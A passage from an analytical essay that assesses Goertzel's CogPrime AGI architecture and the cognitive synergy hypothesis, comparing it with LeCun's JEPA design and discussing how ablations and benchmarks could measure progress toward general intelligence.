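A walk-through describes what each component would do in an imagined task. In Goertzel's most detailed example, set in a sort of preschool, a teacher asks a CogPrime agent with a robotic or virtual body to build something. After a few false starts, the agent builds an object and asks whether the teacher likes it. The teacher says it is beautiful and asks what it is. The agent calls it a "car man". It has four wheels and a rough chassis, but also a torso, arms and a head.

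The table separates the mechanisms that Goertzel names from what he has to assume for the story to turn out well.

| What the agent does | Mechanism | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Decides to please the teacher | ECAN gives this built-in goal more attention than rivals such as gaining knowledge | The agent understands the request and sees how blocks could satisfy it |
| Starts building, at first partly in its internal simulation | Links learned from past activity connect possible actions with goals | The links are correct, and simulated blocks behave like real ones |
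| Thinks of a car man | Concept blending combines "car" and "man" | The agent recognises this blend as better than the others it produces |
| Works out how to make an arm | MOSES or hill-climbing searches for a procedure, favouring simple ones | The search finds one that works in a reasonable time |
| Predicts how the structure will stand and how the teacher will react | PLN applies patterns such as "tall things often fall down", and the agent simulates the teacher's response | The agent has a good grasp of physics and of the teacher's tastes |
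| Says what it has made | The language generator chooses the most compact adequate description | The agent can tell which descriptions are adequate |

The most convincing parts are about bookkeeping. One describes, in enough detail for a programmer to start work, what happens when the agent takes a failed structure apart. The corresponding items in memory lose their short-term importance but may keep their long-term importance, so the agent can recall them later.

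The argument for concept blending is much less convincing. Goertzel mentions that blending also produces "a lot of stuff that gets thrown out or stored for later use". An agent with 1,000 concepts could form about 500,000 pairs, few of them worth building. The hard part is choosing a good pair, and Goertzel does not explain how the agent does this. Similarly, he suggests that an agent that has seen horses only in pictures and films may use MOSES or hill-climbing to create a horse-recogniser that captures the abstract properties of horses. He identifies the component that would handle the problem but gives little reason to expect it to find a solution.

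The phrase "a few false starts" hides the same difficulty. If the agent has 15 blocks and can put each in any of ten places, there are 10¹⁵ ways to build. Someone worried about combinatorial explosion wants to know whether the agent needs three attempts or three million, and Goertzel assumes without argument that it needs a few.

A careful walk-through could show that every step has a component to handle it and that each component can use the others' output. That would rule out some basic design errors, but not components that are too slow or too weak. Goertzel presents the story as a conjecture about roughly how a finished system would behave, and he concedes that someone could write a much simpler program for this one task. He also believes that a system capable of such an interaction would not be far from adult human-level intelligence. Even on his own theory, this is true only if the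 system succeeds through the general mechanisms in the story.

### When a process counts as stuck

The argument for synergy explains more specifically how components might keep one another's searches short. PLN needs guidance about which inferences to ignore. ECAN can indicate which statements are important, and a pattern miner can search records of earlier inferences for ones that resemble the current one. If neither gives enough guidance about some category, MOSES can look for patterns among its known members and perhaps find that the category resembles another. PLN can then substitute that other category and check whether the inference now resembles one that succeeded before. In return, PLN can reason by analogy about which past solutions might help MOSES with a new problem.

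MOSES and PLN can help contain each other's combinatorial explosion if the problems they pass to each other are much smaller than the ones they are stuck on. This may sound circular, since each relies on the other to deal with a problem they both have. Suppose an inference takes eight steps with ten options at each, which makes 100 million paths. If the other processes cut the options to three per step, only 6,561 paths remain. If they cut them only to eight, nearly 17 million remain, and the system has also used computation to do the pruning. Goertzel gives reasons to expect some pruning but does not estimate how much.

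His 2017 paper, which gave the cost inequality for a detour through another process, also defines when a process needs help. Each process has a controller that uses the system's history to judge what the process could usefully do next. For every pattern P that the process might bring about, the controller estimates four numbers between 0 and 1. In simplified notation, g is how well P goes with achieving the system's goals, and e is the chance that the process can bring P about with the resources it has. The other two, c₁ and c₂, are the controller's confidence in g and e. Then

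stuckness = 1 − max{P} (g · c₁ · e · c₂)

If the best option has g = 0.8, c₁ = 0.9, e = 0.5 and c₂ = 0.5, the product is 0.18 and the stuckness is 0.82. A process counts as stuck when the system's estimates are low for every available move. This is a sensible basis for deciding when to ask for help, but the estimates can be wrong. The measure would count a process as stuck if it had an excellent but unfamiliar move, and would miss a stuck process whose estimates were overconfident.

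Goertzel then defines synergy between two processes as occurring when, much of the time, exactly one of them is stuck. His index of synergy averages the frequency of such cases over different degrees of stuckness, with weights he doesn't specify. For example, if stuckness is all or nothing and PLN and MOSES are each stuck on 40% of problems, independent failures would leave exactly one stuck on 48% of problems and both on 16%. If they get stuck on the same problems, both are stuck on 40% and adding MOSES doesn't help. If they never get stuck on the same problem, at least one of them can always make progress.

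The index does not require either process to help the other. A chess program and a speech recogniser would score highly on a mixture of chess problems and recordings, even though neither could use the other's unfinished work. The cost inequality adds this requirement, but Goertzel only conjectures that processes with a high degree of synergy will often satisfy the inequality. He also conjectures that such processes represent problems similarly enough for easy translation, but not so similarly that they get stuck in the same places.

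If measurements showed that the index was high and the detours used few resources, that would be good evidence that the components limit one another's combinatorial explosions on the tasks tested. The paper reports no such measurements for CogPrime. It also reports that OpenCog's processes did not yet systematically choose their steps as the model assumes, a change the team planned for 2017–18.

Experiments have shown that the components can help one another to some extent. *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation* (Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated synergy between inference and attention on "a very simple logical inference problem". In *Speculative scientific inference via synergetic combination* (2015), MOSES found patterns in gene-expression data and PLN generalised them using a biological ontology,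 a structured catalogue of biological concepts. These results do not establish how often such help would arrive when a much larger system needed it.

### Whether "emergence" explains anything

Goertzel says that the large structures he expects in CogPrime's knowledge network will "emerge". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had already criticized this use of the word in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He argued that calling intelligence an emergent phenomenon explains nothing, because it leads to no new predictions. His test is to delete the word. The belief that intelligence is an emergent product of neurons leads to the same predictions without "emergent". Yudkowsky doesn't object to saying that one thing emerges from another if a specific model follows.

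*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) criticises people who hope to build an AI without understanding how it would work. It argues that not knowing how a system solves a problem is a fact about the observer, so this ignorance cannot be what makes the system succeed. On this view, a designer who expects intelligence to appear once enough brain-like parts are in place is relying on ignorance.

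The best reply in the CogPrime texts is Goertzel's list of the structures he expects and some of the conditions for them. He writes that PLN and pattern mining will very likely organise the system's knowledge into a hierarchy if the environment is hierarchical, though they need not. He thinks the system is likely to develop models of itself and others that reflect one another if it has to deal with minds that study, predict and judge it. He also predicts that the system will form useful clusters of associated items if only a few items can be highly important at once, because the resulting groups will be small enough to reason about.

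Experimenters could test such predictions by raising one copy of the system among other agents and another alone, or by enlarging the focus of attention and checking whether the clusters become less clear. The objection is therefore wrong if it means that CogPrime's theory predicts nothing. But the tests would be less informative than they look. Goertzel says that biases towards several of these structures run throughout the design, so finding the structures would partly confirm that the designers had put them there.

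Yudkowsky's complaint is much stronger against the next step, the claim that these structures will produce intelligence. A system could have a neat hierarchy of concepts and a model of itself and still be bad at solving problems. Goertzel explains why such structures would be useful, but he does not show that they would produce any particular level of ability.

### Solving the unlimited case first

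In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), recommended that theory begin with the parts of the problem that would remain unsolved even with unlimited computation. He imagined programming a computer the size of Jupiter to produce as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to write such a program, even with that much computing power. Soares inferred that people did not yet understand part of the problem, and that faster hardware alone would not fix this. His main concern was safety, since he thought it dangerous to build a powerful system without understanding why it works.

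Chess is an encouraging precedent. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. No real machine could do this, but Shannon also proposed a practical version that looks a limited number of moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, was a far more elaborate program of this type.

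Goertzel had already objected to relying on theorems about reasoners with unlimited computing power in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser, 2012), an exchange with Soares's predecessor, Luke Muehlhauser. One of his examples was Richard Cox's argument that reasoning under uncertainty should follow probability theory. Cox assumes, among other things, that different routes to the same conclusion must give it the same degree of belief. Goertzel pointed out that only a mind with arbitrarily large computing power could always meet this condition. A limited reasoner might reach 70% by one chain of inference and 55% by another and have no time to reconcile them, so Cox's theorem does not apply to it.

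Muehlhauser replied that finite minds can approximate the ideal, and that science works better than faith because it is a closer approximation. Goertzel answered that no theorem identifies the best way to reason with severely limited computing resources, so it is "an act of faith" to assume that following the rules of probability is best.

He seems right about the mathematics. The best method for a limited reasoner need not be a cut-down version of the best method for an unlimited one, although in chess it more or less was. But studying the unlimited case can still lead to good methods, even if it doesn't prove that they are best. For example, OpenCog's own program learner favours short programs, and Goertzel says Solomonoff induction motivated that preference.

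Theorems about agents with unlimited computation, such as AIXI, cannot support or refute the cognitive synergy hypothesis, on which CogPrime most depends. Such an agent can search through every possibility, so it has no combinatorial explosion to overcome and nothing to gain from synergy. The theorems could still reveal faults that more computation would not fix. For example, a goal system that pursues the wrong thing would be a serious objection to Goertzel's claim about ethical behaviour.

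### Estimates that new arguments can overturn

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has looked for a rigorous form of argument that is weaker than proof. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes a hypothetical algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematically defined quantity Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ and returns a best guess of Y's value, written G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ). It treats quantities as unrelated unless an argument connects them. A new argument can raise or lower the estimate, whereas no later discovery can overturn a correct proof.

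For example, suppose you want to estimate how many pairs of twin primes (primes that differ by two) there are below 100 without listing them.

1. There are 25 primes below 100, so a number in this range has a 25% chance of being prime. If *n* and *n* + 2 were independent, both would be prime about 1/16 of the time, which gives roughly 6 pairs.
2. Every prime except 2 is odd, and if *n* is odd, so is *n* + 2. Of the 50 odd numbers, 24 are prime, or 48%. The new estimate is 24 × 0.48, or between 11 and 12 pairs.
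3. One of any three consecutive odd numbers is divisible by 3. After the pair 3 and 5, twin primes must therefore lie on either side of a multiple of 6, which leaves 16 possible pairs. Of the 32 numbers in them, 23 are prime, so the estimate is 16 × (23/32)², or about 8. With 3 and 5 included, it is about 9.

The true number is 8. The second step made the estimate worse because its argument, though correct, was incomplete. A theoretical case for an architecture can mislead in the same way if it covers only some of the relevant considerations.

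ARC hopes to use heuristic arguments to explain and predict the behaviour of neural networks, but it has not found a fully satisfactory general estimator. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proposed that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that an estimate is too low, the estimate should already have been higher. They explored several ways to formalize this principle and found obstacles to building an estimator whose errors average zero, even in two test problems.

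In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probability that small transformer language models would produce outputs so rare that random sampling would probably never find them. One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for that choice of inputs. Another extrapolates from the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Both did better than random sampling, but importance sampling, which relied less on the network's internals, did best. In a 2025 progress update, ARC's Eric Neyman described the group's more specific goal of beating random sampling at estimating what networks will output.

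A heuristic argument about cognitive synergy might begin by estimating how often PLN and MOSES get stuck on the same problem. If each gets stuck on 40% of problems, the default estimate is 16%, which assumes their failures are independent. Their different search methods are a reason to lower that estimate, but both may get stuck when the system lacks a concept the problem requires, which is a reason to raise it. Goertzel answers that clustering and concept blending could then supply the concept, so the estimate would also have to include how often those two fail. Putting numbers on any of this would require specifying the programs and the mix of problems, as a proof would.

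## What separate parts and half-built systems show

Several of CogPrime's components exist as working code, so researchers can test them, alone or together, instead of estimating how they would behave. But a year before he published the overview, Goertzel argued that a half-built system might perform badly even if the finished one would succeed.

### The ten-component illustration

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, tried to explain why nobody had found a good test of whether a system is, say, halfway to human-level AGI. They call a property "tricky" if whether a system has it depends sensitively on the details of how the system is built. They suggest that general intelligence is tricky when computing resources are limited, and that cognitive synergy is one reason.

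In an example from Goertzel and Wigmore, a system reaches human-level AGI only once it has all ten required components. With eight it is severely impaired, and with six or seven it may be able to do hardly anything. They don't take these numbers literally. They suspect there are many routes to AGI, and a different one might need only seven components.

Synergy of this kind would not by itself hide progress. Suppose that on some test the complete system would score 100, a six-component version scores 5 and the best simple program scores 3 (all invented numbers). The six-component version does poorly, but a funder could see that it beats the simple program. Goertzel and Wigmore therefore also assume that, for any task, there is some system much simpler than any six of the ten components that does the task much better than those six. They call this stronger hypothesis tricky cognitive synergy.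 Under it, the simple program might score 40, and the six-component version would look like a waste of money.

They give two possible reasons. A component that must cooperate with many others may be harder to create than one meant for a simpler system, and it may have to be more complicated. This fits their experience with OpenCog, where preparing a process for tight integration tended to take more work than preparing a similar one to run alone. That is believable, but it only shows that integration takes extra work, not that a partial implementation does worse than something simpler on *every* task. If a task requires language, planning and memory at once, the author of the simpler program has to integrate them too.

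Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that "one shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results". Two-thirds of an AGI system, like two-thirds of a human brain, may not be much use, so a lack of impressive results need not mean that a project is on the wrong path. They admit that they have proved nothing, and say they would love to have a rigorous test that could convince sceptics and funders.

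The comparison with the brain supports them only in part. Tom Michael, a reader who works in neuropsychological assessment, commented that damage to various areas can impair working memory, because those areas must work together. A rarer symptom such as confabulation, in which a patient sincerely reports false memories, may come from damage to one small area. This suggests that an injured brain often loses some abilities and keeps others, a milder pattern than the collapse in the ten-component illustration.

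In the same discussion, Goertzel imagined a test in which AGI systems had to learn a wide variety of tasks that nobody had announced in advance. He predicted that most systems would do very poorly until they reached a critical level of internal completeness, when their abilities would jump and then improve steadily. A jump soon after a team connected the last components would be strong evidence for his theory. Poor results before the jump are much less informative, because he did not say how to recognise the critical level in advance, so a team with a poor system could always conclude that it was not complete enough.

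### How much a weak result should count

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A judge multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio. Suppose a judge gives a design a 10% chance of working, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the half-built system then performs weakly. How much this result changes the odds depends on how strongly the judge expected a design that would eventually work to perform at this stage.

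| What the judge believes about workable designs | Chance of weak results if the design would work | Chance if it would not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the design works, after weak results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-built versions often do respectably | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | 4.5% |
| Tricky synergy holds | 95% | 95% | 1 | 10% |
| Either of these, with equal probability | 67.5% | 95% | 0.71 | 7.3% |

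Goertzel and Wigmore are right that weak results are no evidence against the design for someone who is certain of tricky synergy. Anyone less certain should still lose some confidence. Even someone who is certain is left with 10% confidence that the design will work, because a good explanation for weak results is no reason to expect success. The case for the design needs other evidence.

If weak results are 95% likely whether or not the design would work, impressive ones are 5% likely either way, so they are uninformative too. A project that dismisses its disappointing demonstrations on these grounds can't then cite its successful ones as evidence. Goertzel and Wigmore come close to doing both when they call exciting intermediate results "extremely informative". They could reply that a result can be more specific than "weak" or "impressive". For example, a system might fail at a task while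 its records show one component repeatedly making up for another's failures.

### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, gave a reason to expect more from half-built systems in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, while Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch.

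If each part added brings a 1% chance of interruption, Tempus finishes any one attempt with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Hora finishes any one unit with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.9. Hora must complete 111 units per watch but loses little work at each interruption. Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

Herbert Simon inferred that complex systems are likely to consist of stable sub-assemblies, because systems built that way have time to evolve. He also thought that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within a subsystem are much stronger than interactions between subsystems. Each subsystem behaves almost independently over a short period, and over a long one it depends only on the overall behaviour of the others. In a building with well-insulated rooms, for example, the temperature evens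 out within each room long before it evens out between them.

If a mind is nearly decomposable, researchers can learn a lot about a component by studying it alone, and they should expect working sub-assemblies well before the whole system is complete. CogPrime's designers have deliberately moved partly away from near-decomposability. They want processes to intervene in one another's searches in progress, so a component's short-run behaviour on its own may be a poor guide to what it does in the finished system.

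But a ten-part unit from one of Hora's watches does not tell the time. Simon's argument predicts sub-assemblies that hold together and that a builder can check, which is less than critics of Goertzel and Wigmore want to see. His argument is therefore compatible with Goertzel and Wigmore's position. It is more troubling for a team that cannot check anything until every component is in place. Such a team is working like Tempus, and an error anywhere could ruin the result without the team being able to tell where it was.

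Evolution also suggests that a team could instead build crude versions of all ten components before perfecting any of them. Our ancestors' brains were complete brains that kept animals alive, not human brains with a third of the parts missing. If the crude system did badly, the team could still blame the crudeness of its components, but no longer the lack of some of them.

### Loosemore's objection to gradual improvement

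Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, commented on the post that he agreed with its general direction but expected trickiness inside the components as well as between them. He described one space of possible designs, each a complete choice of mechanisms, and another of the behaviours they produce. Developers hope that a slightly better system will have slightly different mechanisms, so that they can improve it in small steps. Loosemore thought the mapping between the spaces would often be too rough for this. Even the smallest improvement in behaviour might require an enormous change of mechanism that nobody could find. The programmers would then keep adjusting parameters without making progress or knowing why.

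Goertzel agreed that most of OpenCog's modules were tricky inside. He thought careful analysis could still produce a workable design, and that people and software would then tune its parameters. Loosemore thought this tuning might get stuck. He proposed staying as close as possible to the human mind's design, because evolution had presumably found a region where the mapping is relatively smooth. CogPrime borrows from cognitive psychology but departs from the brain in several ways, so in his view its builders give up some of this protection.

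If Loosemore is right, good partial results are also unreliable. A promising prototype might be impossible to improve, and one small change might greatly improve a hopeless one. He gave theoretical reasons for this but no measurements. Researchers could test the claim near a running system's current settings by changing a parameter by 1%, then 5%, then 20%, and plotting the scores. A smooth curve would show that tuning is feasible in that range, but not what happens when someone adds a component.

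Loosemore also wanted evaluators to consider how a system acquired its skills. A coffee-making robot would interest him only if the same system had a history of learning skills up to and including that one. Goertzel replied that a programmer could build in the finished skills and have the system reveal them gradually.

### Measuring synergy with four scores

In his comments, Goertzel accepted that a team can measure its progress in terms of its own theory. He doubted that anyone could measure it purely from a system's accomplishments, without understanding its internals or having any faith in its principles. Ablation, which removes a component and measures what the system loses, falls between these two approaches. An outsider can interpret the result without accepting the theory, and a system can show synergy even if it performs worse than a specialised program. Goertzel also told Michael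 that software is easier to study than a brain, because a researcher can look inside, make a small adjustment and see its effects.

To measure the synergy between components A and B, a researcher needs scores for four versions of the system. These scores are invented.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 10 | 25 |
| **With A** | 20 | 70 |

On its own, A adds 10 points to the basic system and B adds 15. If their contributions simply added up, the system with both would score 35. It scores 70, so the interaction is

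70 − 20 − 25 + 10 = 35

Removing one component at a time from the full system would not give this number. Removing A lowers the score by 45 points, and removing B lowers it by 50. These losses add up to 95 points, more than the system's whole score, because the sum counts the interaction twice.

A larger test estimates the interaction more precisely. If each score is the percentage solved out of 100 separate tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about 19 to 51 percentage points. With 20 tasks per version, it runs from about 0 to 70, so the apparent synergy could be luck.

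Even a clear interaction may not be cognitive synergy. An engine and a set of wheels interact strongly, since neither can move a car alone, but the engine does not help the wheels solve a problem. Two programs that never communicate can also produce a small interaction. If A solves 20% of tasks and B independently solves 25%, between them they solve 40% (1 − 0.8 × 0.75). Using 40 in place of 70 gives an interaction of 5.

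Researchers therefore need a fifth version, in which A and B have the same total computing time as before but cannot exchange unfinished work. If the score fell from 70 to 40, the exchange would account for 30 points. That effect is much closer to what Goertzel's formal model describes, in which one process helps a stuck process continue.

In a null result, the version with both components would score about 35, and the interaction would be about zero. Both components might still be useful. The tasks may have been so easy that neither component got stuck, or the code that translates between them may have been poor. The interaction would also be zero if the tasks were so hard that all four versions scored zero.

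Alternatively, A and B may need a third component before they can help each other. Ten components form 45 pairs, and testing every pair requires 56 systems (one with none of the components, ten with one and 45 with two). If the design did nothing until all ten were present, every test would give a null result, even though the complete system worked.

Goertzel's theory explains how MOSES, the program learner, could help the reasoning engine PLN past a particular kind of obstacle, and the explanation doesn't involve most of the other components. A fair test would use problems where PLN has been shown to stall. The researchers would first confirm that MOSES and the translation work on simple cases, and publish the interaction they expected. Suppose a null result had a 30% chance if the claimed synergy were real and a 90% chance if it were not. A null result would then have a likelihood ratio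 of one-third and would seriously weaken the claim about PLN and MOSES. How much it should count against CogPrime as a whole depends on how far the design relies on that pair.

### What OpenCog's developers tried

In 2007 and 2008, developers used a variant of OpenCog to control dogs in a virtual world. According to Goertzel's overview, the dogs learned new behaviours from imitation and reinforcement. They responded to commands and questions in ordinary language, explored their world spontaneously, and used memories of their experiences to guide later learning. He does not claim that they were nearly as intelligent as real dogs.

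Preliminary experiments in 2009 and 2010 connected OpenCog to a Nao, a small humanoid robot. A separate subsystem handled low-level perception and movement, and Goertzel calls the team's link between it and OpenCog "extremely simplistic". He suspected that a reasonably capable perception system between OpenCog and the robot would be enough for moderate abilities. He thought robustly intelligent robotics would require that system and OpenCog to exchange detailed feedback as they worked.

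These trials show that several components can run together and control a body, which rules out the most basic kind of integration failure. They are weak evidence of synergy, because a list of what the dogs could do does not show how well they would have done with a component switched off.

*Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, 2011) is the paper that deals most directly with the two kinds of learning. It describes the architecture applied to virtual agents and robots, and discusses in some detail how synergy appears in the algorithms that learn procedures and facts. An experimenter can use an account of where two algorithms should help each other to choose which connection to cut, but the account is no substitute for the four scores.

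The later gene-expression study, *Speculative scientific inference via synergetic combination*, comes closer to the evidence needed because it combined MOSES and PLN on a practical problem. But it used PLN only after MOSES had found patterns, so PLN could not help MOSES find them. The theory also requires PLN to help when MOSES is stuck and has found nothing useful.

Some OpenCog components have been more successful alone. Goertzel mentions unpublished commercial uses of MOSES in financial prediction, genetics and marketing. These uses make it likely that MOSES is a useful program learner. They also suggest that a component designed for an integrated system can be simple enough to compete on its own, which slightly weakens one reason for believing in tricky synergy.

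### LeCun's architecture, module by module

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed another integrated architecture in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Much of the later work on it uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA is a network that learns to predict an abstract description of what it has not seen, instead of every pixel. Given a video of a tree in the wind, it can predict that the tree will stay where it is without predicting how each leaf will move.

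LeCun's design has six modules, and researchers have made much more progress on some than on others.

| Module | Its job | Progress in JEPA work by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | Built, as networks that turn images into features |
| World model | Predicts what will follow from an action | Built, with tests in simulation and on robots |
| Actor | Finds good sequences of actions | Partly built, as a search through the model's predictions |
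| Cost | Rates situations using built-in drives and a trained critic | Usually replaced by the distance from a goal that a person supplies |
| Short-term memory | Stores recent and predicted states | Little tested as a separate module |
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for each task | No general version |

*RoboJEPA* (2026) shows how the more advanced modules fit together. A person supplies an image of the desired outcome, and the system converts it into features. At every step, it searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted result is closest to those features. The largest predictor has 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which its developers believe is a record for a JEPA.

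Predicting in features instead of pixels can also save a lot of time. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a JEPA trained to predict the effects of a robot's actions, needs about 16 seconds to plan each action. Planning by generating pixels takes about four minutes under comparable conditions. Even with V-JEPA 2-AC, a task of 20 actions would require more than five minutes of planning. The survey also cites an analysis of what makes JEPAs good at physical planning. The key was combining prediction in features with giving the model the actions as input.

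LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to divide a complicated task into sub-goals. *H-JEPA* (2026) tackles part of this problem with a hierarchy of models, in which higher levels predict further ahead and ignore fast-changing details that are unpredictable over that time. The planner can then break a long task into shorter ones, and it outperformed a planner without a hierarchy while using less computation. The researchers also improved the accuracy of the system's offline plans on videos of real robots, but had not yet tested whether this helps a physical robot that must keep correcting its actions as it sees the results. *LeWAM* (2026), which uses JEPAs to model both the world and a robot's actions, reports tests on physical robots as well as in simulation.

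This record counts against any general rule that a half-built architecture can't produce useful results. A world model is easy to test early, because anyone can compare its predictions with what happened. But its success is only modest evidence for the complete design, since predicting the effects of actions is useful to a robot even if the other modules fail. Suppose good world models had a 95% chance of appearing if LeCun's architecture would work and a 70% chance if it would not. Their appearance would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 in the architecture's favour. Their failure to appear would have had a ratio of one-sixth, which is stronger evidence against the design than their appearance is for it.

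### Removing memory and planning from a language-model agent

Developers of language-model agents can run ablations more easily than CogPrime's designers, because the underlying model can do a good deal without the added components. In *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) put 25 simulated characters in a small virtual town. Each had a record of its experiences, a planning component, and a "reflection" component that drew general conclusions from the record. The researchers interviewed the characters and asked 100 people to rank the answers from different versions of the characters by believability.

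On a scale that converts such rankings into ratings, the full system scored 29.9. It scored 26.9 without reflection, 25.6 without reflection or planning, and 21.2 without reflection, planning or access to the record of experiences. Each removal made the characters less believable, which is good evidence that the components contributed something. But the ratings don't measure competence, since a character can give a convincing interview without being able to do much.

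The ratings also cannot show whether planning and reflection made each other more effective. The researchers removed the components cumulatively, so they had scores for memory alone, memory with planning, and memory with planning and reflection. To measure that effect, they would also have needed to test a version with memory and reflection but no planning.

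## Testing a system that runs

Once a system can attempt whole tasks, a judge can measure what it achieves instead of relying on how believable it seems. One achievement, however impressive, is weak evidence of general intelligence. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Adams, Arel and colleagues point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) that moving its technology to insurance or call-centre work would require reprogramming much of it.

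### Choosing the tasks

In *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, Rohrer lists breadth as one of seven criteria for a good test. He thinks researchers are strongly tempted to narrow the range of tasks, because narrow systems produce eye-catching results and attract funding. The tasks should also require different methods. If the same search procedure can play twenty board games well, those games amount to little more than one test.

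The designers should not know the tasks in advance, because they could then build their own solutions into the program. Adams and colleagues describe a competition in which a system has to learn video games that its developers had never heard of. The system receives only the picture, the sound and the score, and acts through an ordinary controller. The judges record how long it takes to learn each game and how well it ends up playing.

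Learning time matters because very different systems can reach the same final score. Suppose two systems reach 80 points at a new game, one after ten minutes of play and the other after a thousand hours. The fast learner provides better evidence of generality, unless it had already practised on hundreds of similar games, so the judge also needs to know what it did before the test. Testing on new games also partly addresses Goertzel's worry that a programmer could build in finished skills and have the system reveal them gradually.

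A score is hard to interpret without a simple rival program for comparison. If an architecture with ten components averages 60 points and a program that tries random actions and repeats whatever worked averages 55, the architecture's complexity adds little. The rival should attempt the whole set of tasks, since a specialised chess program will beat almost any general system at chess. In 2026 an obvious choice is an off-the-shelf language model in a simple harness (the software that gives a model its memory, tools and instructions during a test). If the architecture itself contains a language model, the rival should be that model on its own, with the same amount of computation.

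Someone other than a system's builders should choose both the tasks and the rival system it is compared with. Rohrer admits that AGI researchers may be tempted to recommend tests their own systems are likely to excel at.

### Fourteen areas of competence

In a paper that grew out of a 2009 workshop, Adams and colleagues (twelve researchers, including Goertzel) list 14 areas of human competence: perception, actuation (physical skills), memory, learning, reasoning, planning, attention, motivation, emotion, social interaction, communication, modelling oneself and others, quantitative skills, and building or creating things. They call the list intuitive and say that cognitive science cannot yet supply a complete one. They leave the areas unordered because some teams begin with perception and movement and others with language and inference.

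To turn an area into a test, the researcher chooses a setting and a task within it. These examples come from the paper.

| Setting | Area | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual preschool | Learning | Learn to build a pyramid of blocks faster when the teacher adds spoken instruction to demonstration and reward |
| Virtual preschool | Modelling others | Say where Sam thinks the ball is, after Ben has moved it while Sam was out of the room |
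| Robot preschool | Memory | Recall events that came with unusually large or small rewards more accurately than events at random times |
| A stranger's house | Reasoning | Make coffee with incomplete equipment, such as a drip pot without its top |

The pyramid and memory tasks are particularly well designed. Each compares the same system's performance under two conditions, so a built-in skill at stacking blocks would not be enough to pass.

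The paper also suggests that a system that did well on tasks covering 25% of the areas, in several settings, would represent interesting progress. At 50% its creators could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they could claim to be almost there. With 14 areas, the thresholds are about four, seven and thirteen areas.

The percentages don't measure how much work remains. A team will probably work on the easier areas first, so the last one could take longer than the other thirteen together, or might be impossible for that design. Adams and colleagues quote a warning by John Laird and Robert Wray that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may not be extendable to meet the rest without failing the first ones. The workshop left this problem to individual research teams, but it is a reason to doubt that a system with a high percentage is "almost there".

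Low coverage is also ambiguous. In Goertzel and Wigmore's ten-component illustration, a system with six or seven components can do hardly anything, so it might cover none of the areas shortly before it covers most of them. High coverage is therefore more informative than low coverage, at least for someone who takes tricky synergy seriously. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, still described measures of partial progress as "controversial and problematic", but thought it might be relatively straightforward to test whether a system had reached human level.

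### Solving each task separately

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a team could game such a list by writing a narrow program for each task and adding a few lines of code that recognise the task and start the right program. They call this the "big switch statement" approach. A system built this way could reach 100% coverage without general intelligence.

They reply that many of the areas involve learning, so even the narrow programs would have to learn a good deal. They add that testers can draw the setting from a broad class, such as any preschool instead of one the team has seen. Their best example is the coffee test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen and makes coffee to the householder's taste. A team could store facts about every coffee machine on the market, but storing the hand movements for every machine in every kitchen would be impractical.

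This is convincing for coffee but much less so for the question about Sam, because psychologists have used versions of that question for decades. A system trained on their papers could answer it from its resemblance to the published versions.

Evaluators can detect gaming by having outsiders write new tasks of the same kind. If a system scores 90 on the published tasks and 40 on equally difficult new ones, much of its original score came from preparation for the published ones. Evaluators can also combine areas that the published tasks test separately. Fourteen areas form 91 pairs and 364 triples, and the author of a switch statement would need to anticipate each combination. An integrated architecture should have an advantage because its components are supposed to work together without a special program for each case.

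### Newell's criteria and the problem of good fits

ACT-R and some other architectures are also theories of the human mind. High scores are not enough for these, since a system can solve a problem in a way no person would. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI and a creator of Soar, listed what a theory of human cognition should account for. John Anderson, the main author of ACT-R, and Christian Lebiere condensed his lists into twelve criteria in *The Newell Test for a Theory of Cognition* (2003).

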